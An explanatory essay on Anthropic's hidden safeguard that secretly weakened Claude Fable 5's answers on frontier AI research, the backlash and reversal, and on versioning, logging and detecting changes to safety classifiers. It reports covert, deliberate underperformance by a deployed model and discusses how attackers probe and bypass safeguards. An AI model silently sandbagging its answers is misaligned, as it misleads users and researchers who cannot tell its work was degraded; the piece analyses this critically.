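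In this fourth area, Anthropic would not notify users or switch them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic listed the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". In the original passage, quoted by Simon Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It also expected the model to "still respond helpfully to user requests", according to an excerpt in thezvi's newsletter.

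Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but that prohibition does little to stop the customers most willing to violate it.

The reaction began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". In his newsletter, Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, even oversensitive ones, and asked why AI research didn't get a visible classifier too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits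 on Claude Fable 5*.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He expected it to increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding everyone else back. He proposed that the leading company instead agree not to use its top model for frontier AI work, while letting everyone else do so.

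Willison, who blogs about AI models, disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that conflicts with Anthropic's goals. He believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions, which isn't quite right. In 2025 Anthropic had described response steering, in which it adds instructions to a developer's prompt, though few people seem to have noticed.

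According to Understanding AI, Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, June 10. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic kept the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended it partly on national security grounds. A spokesperson said that the United States and its allies had an edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude shouldn't help adversaries catch up. This defense did not address Howard's objection. Critics also suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid helping competitors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, and making the safeguard visible couldn't settle that question either.

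### Why a provider might hide a safeguard

In a post to developers, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the safeguards. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives.

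Research strongly supports the first half of this argument, that attackers find gaps in a safeguard more easily when they can see which of their requests it flags. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point on Anthropic's behalf.

Suppose a provider wants to block requests about training a model on 10,000 chips but allow a student's questions about training one on two. If the safeguard is visible, someone with a prohibited request can see when a version of it gets through, so the provider also has to block many requests in between, including some from universities and small companies. If the safeguard is hidden, the provider can allow those requests.

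Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 30 legitimate answers in a million, and a visible one that is equally hard to get around wrongly blocks 300. The hidden safeguard does less damage overall unless each of its mistakes is more than ten times as harmful. But a visible mistake may require only a second request to Opus 4.8, which costs well under a dollar, while a hidden one could take up an engineer's afternoon. On those assumptions, the visible safeguard is better.

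*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if hiding a safeguard makes it harder to beat, Anthropic didn't hide the ones for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. One possible reason is that a weakened answer still helps a little. Slowing a competitor down may be enough for Anthropic's purpose, but a hacker shouldn't get even partial help. Hidden weakening would also endanger honest users, because a company that asked for a security review and got a deliberately incomplete one would believe its software was safe.

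Commenters on the post disagreed about whether secrecy would work against a well-funded opponent. One expected a foreign laboratory to learn to recognise weakened answers within hours. Another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the model at full strength. The second commenter has a point, but recognising weakened answers would be even harder for everyone else, such as a graduate student who can't run the large comparisons that a laboratory with hundreds of engineers can.

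The argument about speed is the weakest part of Anthropic's case. The company announced a visible replacement about a day after the launch and promised it for the same week. It could probably have launched with a visible version, though with more false positives. Lambert thought a company that can't meet its own safety targets should delay the release.

### Debugging, appeals and research

Suppose tonight's advisory concerns a library that spreads model training across many machines. The company uses it to train a small model that sorts support tickets. This work is unrelated to frontier AI, but the source files look like distributed training infrastructure, which is one of Anthropic's examples.

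Under the original design, the patching agent would have received an ordinary answer from Fable 5, with a normal stop reason, even if a safeguard had mistakenly flagged its request. If the patch then failed its test, the developer might have blamed the prompt, the advisory or bad luck. Developers usually find the cause of a refusal by removing one piece of the request at a time until the refusal stops, but here there would have been no refusal. The developer would have had to run each version of the request dozens of times and compare the quality of the patches, without a baseline, since Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to approved organisations.

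Weakening a model can also have effects that are hard to contain. Anthropic reports in its revised system card that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures that looked like distress. The launched version didn't increase these signs of distress. Still, a developer who saw such failures would probably have reported a bug in the model and might have spent days trying to reproduce it.

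After a visible refusal, the developer could easily have sent the advisory to Opus 4.8, a cheaper model that would have used its full capability on the patch. With a hidden safeguard, the company pays Fable 5's price for an answer that could be worse than Opus 4.8's.

People can't contest a safeguard they don't know about, and this hurts the provider too. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that complaints about visible refusals have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise. Without those complaints, Anthropic would lose the evidence and much of the pressure to improve. The post also warns that a hidden safeguard could gradually cover more topics. Users might notice that the model had become worse at something without knowing why.

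Hiding a safeguard makes it hard to reassure people about its scope. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" when asked about AI for Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's stated target was far narrower, but neither he nor anyone else outside the company could test whether the classifier kept to it.

Hidden safeguards also cause problems for researchers who measure the model. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, it could report how many runs had switched to Opus 4.8, so readers knew that the score reflected two models. If a university tested Fable 5 on building training software and a hidden safeguard weakened a fifth of the answers, it would unknowingly publish the wrong score for Fable 5's ability. Later papers would then cite a score that measures neither the full model nor any substitute.

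Such an error could matter for safety. A common worry is that advanced models will speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage, and outside researchers test for this with the kind of task the safeguard targeted. Hidden weakening would make the model look less able to speed up AI research than it is. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, some safety researchers were also reluctant to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

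### How much suspicion is justified

Critics also said that a hidden safeguard makes people distrust answers it never touched. Whether that distrust is justified depends on how often the safeguard acts on their own requests.

Assume that 5% of the model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons, and that every answer the safeguard touches is poor. Both figures are invented for the example. If the safeguard touches a share *r* of all requests, the share of poor answers that come from it is:

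*r* ÷ (*r* + 0.05 × (1 − *r*))

For 100,000 requests, this gives:

| Share of requests affected | Poor answers from the safeguard | Poor answers for ordinary reasons | Safeguard's share of poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 30 | About 5,000 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,500 | 69% |

A customer who blamed the safeguard for a poor answer would be wrong more than 99% of the time at Anthropic's average rate of 0.03%, but right more often than not at a company where the safeguard affected 10% of requests. A rate of 10% is plausible because Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The second row of the table may better describe a company that only sometimes works on training software.

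Assuming that every affected answer is poor may overstate the safeguard's harm. If only half were poor, the safeguard's share at the 10% company would fall from 69% to about 53%.

In practice, a company wouldn't know which row applied to it. Suppose 100 companies do some machine-learning work, and the safeguard affects 10% of requests at five of them and none at the other 95. A company that knows these figures but not which group it belongs to should estimate about a 9% chance that the safeguard caused any given poor answer. The true figure is zero for the 95 companies, but they would still have reason to check, and each check would take time and find nothing.

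So the critics were right about companies near the boundary of frontier AI work. Nearly everyone else, such as someone using Fable 5 to write sales reports, had no good reason to worry, though some probably worried anyway.

The research organisation Forethought points out in *Notes on Inference Integrity* that a visible flag removes this doubt only if users can trust that unflagged answers have not been altered. Under Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, Claude should make clear where it is falling short and should not deceptively sandbag (hold back on purpose). The hidden safeguard plausibly made the deployed system do what Claude is supposed to avoid. Forethought also notes that a company could use the same kind of mechanism to change answers for one political party or one person, and that governments could pressure companies to do so.

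Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, and that they publish a "system spec" covering the whole deployed system as well as the model. Outsiders would find a pledge hard to verify, but it would give employees a clear standard for reporting violations, and Forethought hopes independent checks will follow. Anthropic's reversal was narrower. It covered frontier AI development but not response steering, so an unflagged answer from Claude may still come from a prompt Anthropic has changed.

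### What changed after the reversal

On June 11, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in its changelog. When Anthropic stops an API request for this reason, the request now gets the refusal category `frontier_llm`. The patching agent's developer could therefore find the problem with the training library by reading one field.

Anthropic warned that false positives might rise as it refined the classifiers, as one would expect from its argument for hidden safeguards. Some users soon reported mistakes. A reader of Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* said the classifier had flagged a question about why few people had followed up a niche 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published paper, and said Opus did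 the work so well that only the notice revealed the switch.

These reports show that the visible classifier made mistakes, but not that it made more than the hidden safeguard did. Nobody could have complained about the hidden safeguard's mistakes, so complaints were bound to rise once it became visible. Anthropic's revised card also gives no new estimate to compare with the original 0.03%.

By September, Anthropic listed its frontier-development classifier among those with the lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic also charges for this classifier's refusals, as it does for some others, even when they come before any output, to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge partly addresses the original worry about probing, and it does not require hiding the safeguard from developers.

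Lambert remained unhappy about the restriction but found the visible version workable. He could now test Fable 5 on his own work and see whether it restricted him. He wrote that the silent manipulation had damaged his trust in Anthropic more than a restriction on access would have. Willison also welcomed the change, but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### How much to disclose

There is a lot of room between hiding a safeguard and publishing how it works.

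| What the provider reports | What it lets a developer do | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Compare the quality of many answers | Little from any one request |
| A bare refusal | Try another model, count refusals, contact support | Which requests fail |
| A refusal with a category | Choose a response for each policy area | Which safeguard reacted |
| Detailed reasons, for verified customers only | Fix the prompt | Nothing more, without access to a verified account |

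The biggest step is from telling developers nothing to returning a bare refusal, which gives them most of what they need to keep an application running but also gives attackers the feedback that worried Anthropic. Once a provider has accepted that risk, naming the category adds little to it, because people who ask for help with malware already know that their request concerns malware. The category is much more useful to the patching agent's developer. An advisory about a training library might trigger a classifier because of its crash code or because of the library's purpose, and the developer can't tell which from a bare refusal.

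Anthropic's written explanations currently add very little to the category. In its sample response, the explanation accompanying the `cyber` category is that the request "could enable cyber harm". Developers therefore lose almost no information when the marker for a fallback answer omits this sentence.

A useful explanation would identify the passage that triggered the classifier or show how close the request came to being allowed. An attacker would want the same information, so it makes sense to limit it to customers whose identity and work the provider has checked. A verified company could lose its access if it misused the information, and the provider can notice if its requests start to look like probing. However, someone could steal or rent a verified account, and small teams would have trouble qualifying, as they do with existing verification programmes.

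Lambert goes further and proposes that Anthropic give academics and nonprofit researchers access without these safeguards. A provider that trusts users this much has no refusals to explain to them. Detailed reasons are better suited to customers it trusts only partly, such as a software company that it trusts to see why a request failed but not to use the model without limits.

Providers could also delay the details. The patching agent would still need to know immediately when a request was refused so that it could handle each advisory, but its developer could receive a weekly list of flagged requests and the passages responsible, and use it to fix the prompts. A university could check such a list before publishing a benchmark score. The detailed feedback would be far less useful to an attacker, who would have to wait a week for each round.

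Hiding an intervention is easiest to defend when a provider has strong evidence that one account belongs to an attacker. A notice would prompt the attacker to open another account, and hiding the intervention would affect no other customers. But the provider could be wrong, and a customer mistaken for an attacker would have no way to find out. A time limit and a later notice to the account holder would reduce that harm. Anthropic's original safeguard had neither, and it applied to anyone whose request looked like frontier AI work.

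## Whether safety behaviour can be versioned and its changes logged

The patching agent's developer can learn from a visible refusal what happened to tonight's advisory, but not whether next month's advisories will be treated the same way. Ordinary software provides that assurance through version numbers, along with a changelog that lists what changed in each version. Model providers number their models carefully, but they rarely number the safeguards around them or log changes to those safeguards.

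### What a pinned model name fixes

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier, and an alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest snapshot of that model. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and advised developers to use snapshot identifiers in production.

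*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese provider DeepSeek kept the alias `deepseek-chat` for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

Newer Claude names have no date, so developers can easily mistake them for aliases. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the Claude 4.6 generation, a name such as `claude-opus-4-8` refers to a single snapshot. Anthropic promises not to change the weights (the trained parameters) behind such a name, and to release any updated model under a new name. A model's own tendency to refuse comes from its weights, so pinning a snapshot also keeps that tendency the same.

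The promise doesn't cover the software around the weights. Anthropic says that parts such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change under a fixed name, and that these updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". A classifier can have a larger effect than that. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier, it scored 19 points lower on Mercor's observability tasks than it had in June.

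| Part of the service | Does a pinned name fix it? | How a developer might notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including trained refusals | Yes | The provider releases a new model name |
| Safety classifiers | No | The refusal rate changes |
| Fallback model | Only if the developer names it | The `model` field in the response changes |
| Instructions the provider adds to prompts | No | The answers change, perhaps imperceptibly |
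| Usage policy | No | The provider edits its policy page |

Pinned model names also expire, but on an announced schedule, which classifiers don't have. On September 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which gave developers two months to test a replacement.

### One model name, different safeguards

The cloud services that sell Fable 5 were due to get the August 2026 biology classifier after Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic's help page still listed four of them as "to follow" after the launch of Fable 5.2 on November 9. Developers couldn't tell whether those four still lacked the classifier or the page was out of date.

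The model name doesn't show which safeguard is in place either. According to AWS's *Available models*, Claude Platform on AWS, one of those four services, uses the same model names as Anthropic's own API. A clinic that tested its application on Anthropic's API during the rollout but ran it on AWS could therefore have recorded the correct model name while testing a different safeguard from the one its application ran with.

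Anthropic explained the update in a public post on August 7. But its API release notes, where a developer would probably look first, list four new features for hosted agents on that date and don't mention the classifier. The same notes record when Anthropic added the refusal category `reasoning_extraction` in June, and when it resumed charging for some refusals in September. A developer who follows them will know what a refusal looks like and what it costs, but not when Anthropic changes the conditions that trigger one.

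Sellers also differ in ways unrelated to rollouts. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Amazon Bedrock was due to keep Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it. With open-weight models, the stored weights can differ too, because a host may round them to fewer digits to save memory (quantization). Of the seven hosts Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed its rounding for each model.

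### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour without corresponding public disclosure. In their scoring, a disclosure must link the change to a named version and an effective date. The August update was therefore not silent on Anthropic's own platform, because Anthropic named the model and the date. On the cloud services, it would have been silent if it arrived without a published date.

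The researchers scored nine providers on 29 questions, using only public documentation and ordinary API access. They also scored seven hosts, which run other companies' models, on four further questions. OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of a possible 37, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The average was 16.4. These are some of the results for the nine providers:

| What the provider does | Providers |
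|---|---|
| Offers versioned model names | 9 |
| Keeps a changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a model name that won't silently change | 5 |
| Logs changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| Offers a machine-readable changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

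One count is uncertain because the paper gives it as both four and three in the same sentence.

The last two rows concern version binding, a public link between a safety policy or evaluation and the exact snapshot it applies to. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lacks this link. It gives safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but developers call snapshots with names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. If OpenAI released a second snapshot, a developer couldn't tell from the card which one the scores applied to.

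One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the providers independently, so we don't know how often two raters would have agreed. With nine providers, one different judgement would change a result by 11 percentage points. The results of zero are more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each of them.

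One of these zeros depends on a demanding standard, though. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose API responses an outsider could match to a published evaluation of the same system. Anthropic came close, since it states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and its API returns a model name. The researchers gave no credit because nobody outside Anthropic can verify that the name is accurate or that the classifiers in use are the ones Anthropic tested.

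A regulator might need that proof. The patching agent's developer can probably trust Anthropic to report its own model names correctly. The developer's problem is that no name or number identifies the classifier.

### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can try to detect changes that a provider doesn't announce. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from several months apart. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance improved on some tasks and got worse on others. These were openly different versions, so the study showed how much an update could change but didn't show that anyone had concealed one. Before language models became common, the same researchers had found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested.

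Running benchmarks often enough to catch a change is expensive. One project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day. Dima and colleagues instead compared features of the generated text, such as emotional tone and variety of words. The comparison could tell models apart, but it required thousands of generated reviews, news stories and tweets.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used a much cheaper signal. Some APIs can return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. Even a slight change to the model shifts these numbers, often without visibly affecting the text. The researchers sent the single letter "x", requested one token, and recorded the numbers.

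The numbers also fluctuate for the reasons that make answers vary at temperature 0, so the researchers compared averages. If *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in two periods, and *n* different tokens appeared, the distance between the periods is:

*S* = (|*a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*a<sub>n</sub>* − *b<sub>n</sub>*|) ÷ *n*

In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as one additional training step. The researchers then queried 189 endpoints (each a single model served by a single provider) every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next, and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

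They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, which explains only part of the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring, or about one per endpoint every four years. The other seven providers, which mainly serve open-weight models, had about one per endpoint every year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

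Nobody has confirmed these changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server hardware. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a popular gateway, returned.

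Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that last requirement. They looked for border inputs, which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input alternates unpredictably between the two. A tiny change to the model is enough to break the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

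Border inputs were easy to find. The researchers sent random short prompts three times each and kept those that got more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on about three-quarters of 131 endpoints.

To check for a change, they sent five border inputs three times each. If nothing has changed and two tokens are exactly tied, the chance that all three answers to one input match is 1/4, and the chance that this happens for all five inputs is (1/4)<sup>5</sup>, or about one in a thousand.

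Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier method that used only the output text would cost $67 for similar accuracy. Where an API provides log probabilities, tracking them would cost 14 cents.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, the company redirected requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to a different model, Ministral 3 14B, so even a version number in the name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same.

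Both methods would probably miss a changed safety classifier. A biology classifier should let the letter "x" through before and after an update, and letting a request through doesn't change the main model's probabilities. The methods might detect a new instruction that a provider adds to every prompt, but not one that it adds only to flagged requests. The border-input method also works best at a temperature of 0, which several recent Claude models don't accept.

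The patching agent's developer could adapt the idea by finding advisories near the classifier's threshold, such as ten that Fable 5 refuses about half the time. If Fable 5 refused all ten on the same night, the classifier would probably have become stricter, since the odds of this happening by chance are again about one in a thousand. Ten typical advisories, which almost always get patches, would be less sensitive to a small change. However, like other repeated requests that get flagged, these tests could count against the account.

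Outsiders may also need permission to publish what they find. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad bans on competing uses. One of the six is Cohere, which came second on their scorecard. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

### What EU law requires

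The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build those models into their own products. Annex XII lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the acceptable use policy and the release date, but doesn't mention safety classifiers or changes to them. A voluntary code of practice sets out more detailed commitments for providers on documenting models, monitoring them and reporting updates.

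Abraham and Bucknall point out that these rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial", without clearly defining either word. The European Commission's guidelines include a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. A new classifier doesn't change the main model's weights, so it could block half of an application's requests and still fall far below the threshold. A company whose agent stopped working after such an update would probably struggle to show that the provider had been required to notify it.

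Abraham and Bucknall propose three clearer triggers:

| What changes | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| A component, such as a classifier, system prompt or routing rule | Log the change within a fixed period |
| Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts, beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| The model's capabilities, or its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, by a significant amount | Repeat the full safety evaluation |

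The August biology update would have required a log entry. It might also have required a full evaluation, because it removed about 85% of biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests. A full evaluation seems excessive for a change meant mainly to let people ask about symptoms and lab results. If loosening a classifier meant weeks of testing in every policy area, providers would have a reason to leave overbroad safeguards in place. They could avoid most of the delay by re-evaluating only the area the classifier covers.

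Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that providers could tune their systems to do well on the fixed prompts while behaviour changed elsewhere. The logging rule is harder to game this way because it depends on what the provider changed rather than on how the model scores.

### Safety rules that already have versions

OpenAI publishes dated editions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A developer can compare two editions line by line, but can't tell from a new edition which model snapshots follow it. OpenAI has also released open-weight classifiers, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that take a written policy as input along with the text they check. The patching agent's developer could store such a policy with the agent's code and know which wording applied on any night. Bedrock customers can also save numbered versions of their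 own guardrails. None of these methods lets a developer keep a fixed version of the safeguards that a provider applies to everyone.

Web firewalls offer a closer precedent. A web firewall blocks malicious requests to a website, and AWS maintains groups of firewall rules that its customers can use. AWS has much the same problem as a model provider, because attackers adapt to its rules and a rule that is too strict turns away legitimate visitors. AWS (2026) handles updates to its versioned rule groups in stages:

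1. AWS runs the candidate rules in "count mode" on live traffic. The rules record what they would have blocked without blocking it, and AWS uses the results to reduce false positives.
2. It releases a numbered version that never changes until AWS expires it. Customers can test this version before they adopt it.
3. It moves the default to a new version, which affects customers who haven't chosen one themselves.

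When AWS can't follow the usual schedule, it makes what it calls an exception deployment. It notifies customers as far ahead as it can and again when the deployment starts. If the deployment releases a new numbered version, AWS updates the changelog afterwards. If a new default causes too many false positives, AWS can return to the previous one, usually in less than ten minutes.

Model providers could copy count mode almost directly. Suppose Anthropic plans to introduce a stricter cyber classifier in two weeks. Until then, it could run the new classifier in the background and send each customer the total number of requests it would have blocked. If the patching agent handled 140 advisories in that time and the classifier would have blocked 30, the developer would know that about 21% of the work was at risk. The agent's contract allows 10%, so the developer would have reason to prepare another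 model before the change. A total would be much less useful to an attacker than a result for each request.

An even simpler option would be for Anthropic to add a version number to every response that a classifier had checked, as Bedrock already can for a customer's own guardrail. Suppose a developer's agent gets no refusals on Monday and three on Tuesday. If the classifier version had changed on Tuesday, the developer would suspect the update. If it hadn't, chance or a change elsewhere would be more likely. Attackers would also see that the version had changed, but they can already detect changes by resending a few old requests.

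The Replicate hosting service identifies each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from its files. Any change to the files produces a different code, so a customer can check that two tests used the same deployment. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host that offered this. A provider could publish a hash for each classifier without publishing the classifier.

### A sample changelog entry

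A useful changelog entry has to be readable by a program, and it has to state where the change has taken effect as well as when. For the August update, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "bio-classifier-2",
  "replaces": "bio-classifier-1",
  "models": ["claude-fable-5"],
  "refusal_category": "bio",
  "direction": "looser",
  "fewer_blocks": ["symptoms and lab results",
                   "biology education",
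                   "clinical tasks"],
  "still_blocked": ["virology", "toxicology",
                    "molecular design"],
  "measured_effect": "about 85% fewer biology fallbacks",
  "effective": {
    "Anthropic's own platform": "2026-08-06",
    "Amazon Bedrock": null,
    "Claude Platform on AWS": null,
    "Google Cloud": null,
    "Microsoft Foundry": null
  },
  "emergency": false
}
```

The two classifier names are invented. The other details come from Anthropic's announcement and help page, so publishing them in this form would have given attackers no new information.

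The patching agent's developer could have a program read new entries every night. The program would skip this one, because the agent's work falls under `cyber`. When an entry for a stricter cyber classifier appeared, the program could run the full test suite without waiting for the smaller nightly test to fail. A hospital that used Fable 5 through Bedrock would see that this update concerned its work but had no date for Bedrock, so it would postpone its tests until Anthropic or Amazon added one.

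The `measured_effect` field gives only an average, so the entry also needs the `still_blocked` list, where a drug company could see that its work on molecular design would still trigger the classifier. An entry for a stricter classifier could be vaguer, for example "more blocks during debugging", because a precise list might help people look for gaps.

### Keeping an old safeguard available

AWS lets customers keep an old version of its firewall rules for a while, which mainly endangers the customer's own website. The same option for classifiers, though a natural request, could let a customer use an outdated version to harm someone else. If Anthropic closed a hole in version 2 but left version 1 available to everyone, attackers would request version 1.

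This objection is decisive when an update closes a serious hole, but many updates don't. The August update loosened a classifier, so Anthropic could have left the stricter old version available for months without helping an attacker. A company that wanted time to retest could have stayed on the old version and accepted more refusals. The staggered rollout also suggests that running two versions of a classifier for the same model is technically feasible.

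The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July is a harder case, because it blocked a known bypass. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the report. Keeping the old classifier for another week, at least for customers whose identity Anthropic had checked, would therefore have helped attackers little.

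But Anthropic published this finding 18 days after the government acted. A provider that has just learned of a bypass may not know whether it is trivial or dangerous, so it is reasonable to withdraw the old safeguard before investigating.

Developers can get much of what they need without access to the old version. After switching to a stricter classifier, a provider could keep running the old one for a few weeks only to compare results, without using it to approve requests. The provider could then tell each customer how many of their refusals were new. The patching agent's developer would learn, for instance, that the update caused 12 of the month's 15 refusals, while the hole stayed closed. Running both classifiers would cost more, but only for those weeks.

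If a provider rolls out a stricter classifier to several cloud platforms at different times, attackers can switch to one that still runs the old classifier, and a detailed public changelog would help them find it. The provider should therefore finish the rollout before publishing the dates for each platform, or update every platform at once.

The right amount of notice depends on the change:

| Type of change | Notice | Old safeguard |
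|---|---|---|
| Looser classifier | A log entry on the same day | Can stay available |
| Stricter classifier, no known hole | Two weeks, with results from count mode | Available until the switch |
| Fix for a minor bypass | A few days | Briefly, for verified customers |
| Fix for a severe bypass | None, with a log entry within a day | Withdrawn at once |

The notice periods are only suggestions, and the categories need definitions, since a provider could otherwise call every change an emergency. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks could supply them. A provider could commit to skipping notice only for jailbreaks that score above a set threshold, and publish the score in the log entry. Outsiders couldn't always check the score, because the details of a bypass may have to stay secret for a while. But they could count how often a provider used the exception, and a provider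 that declared an emergency every month would have to explain why.
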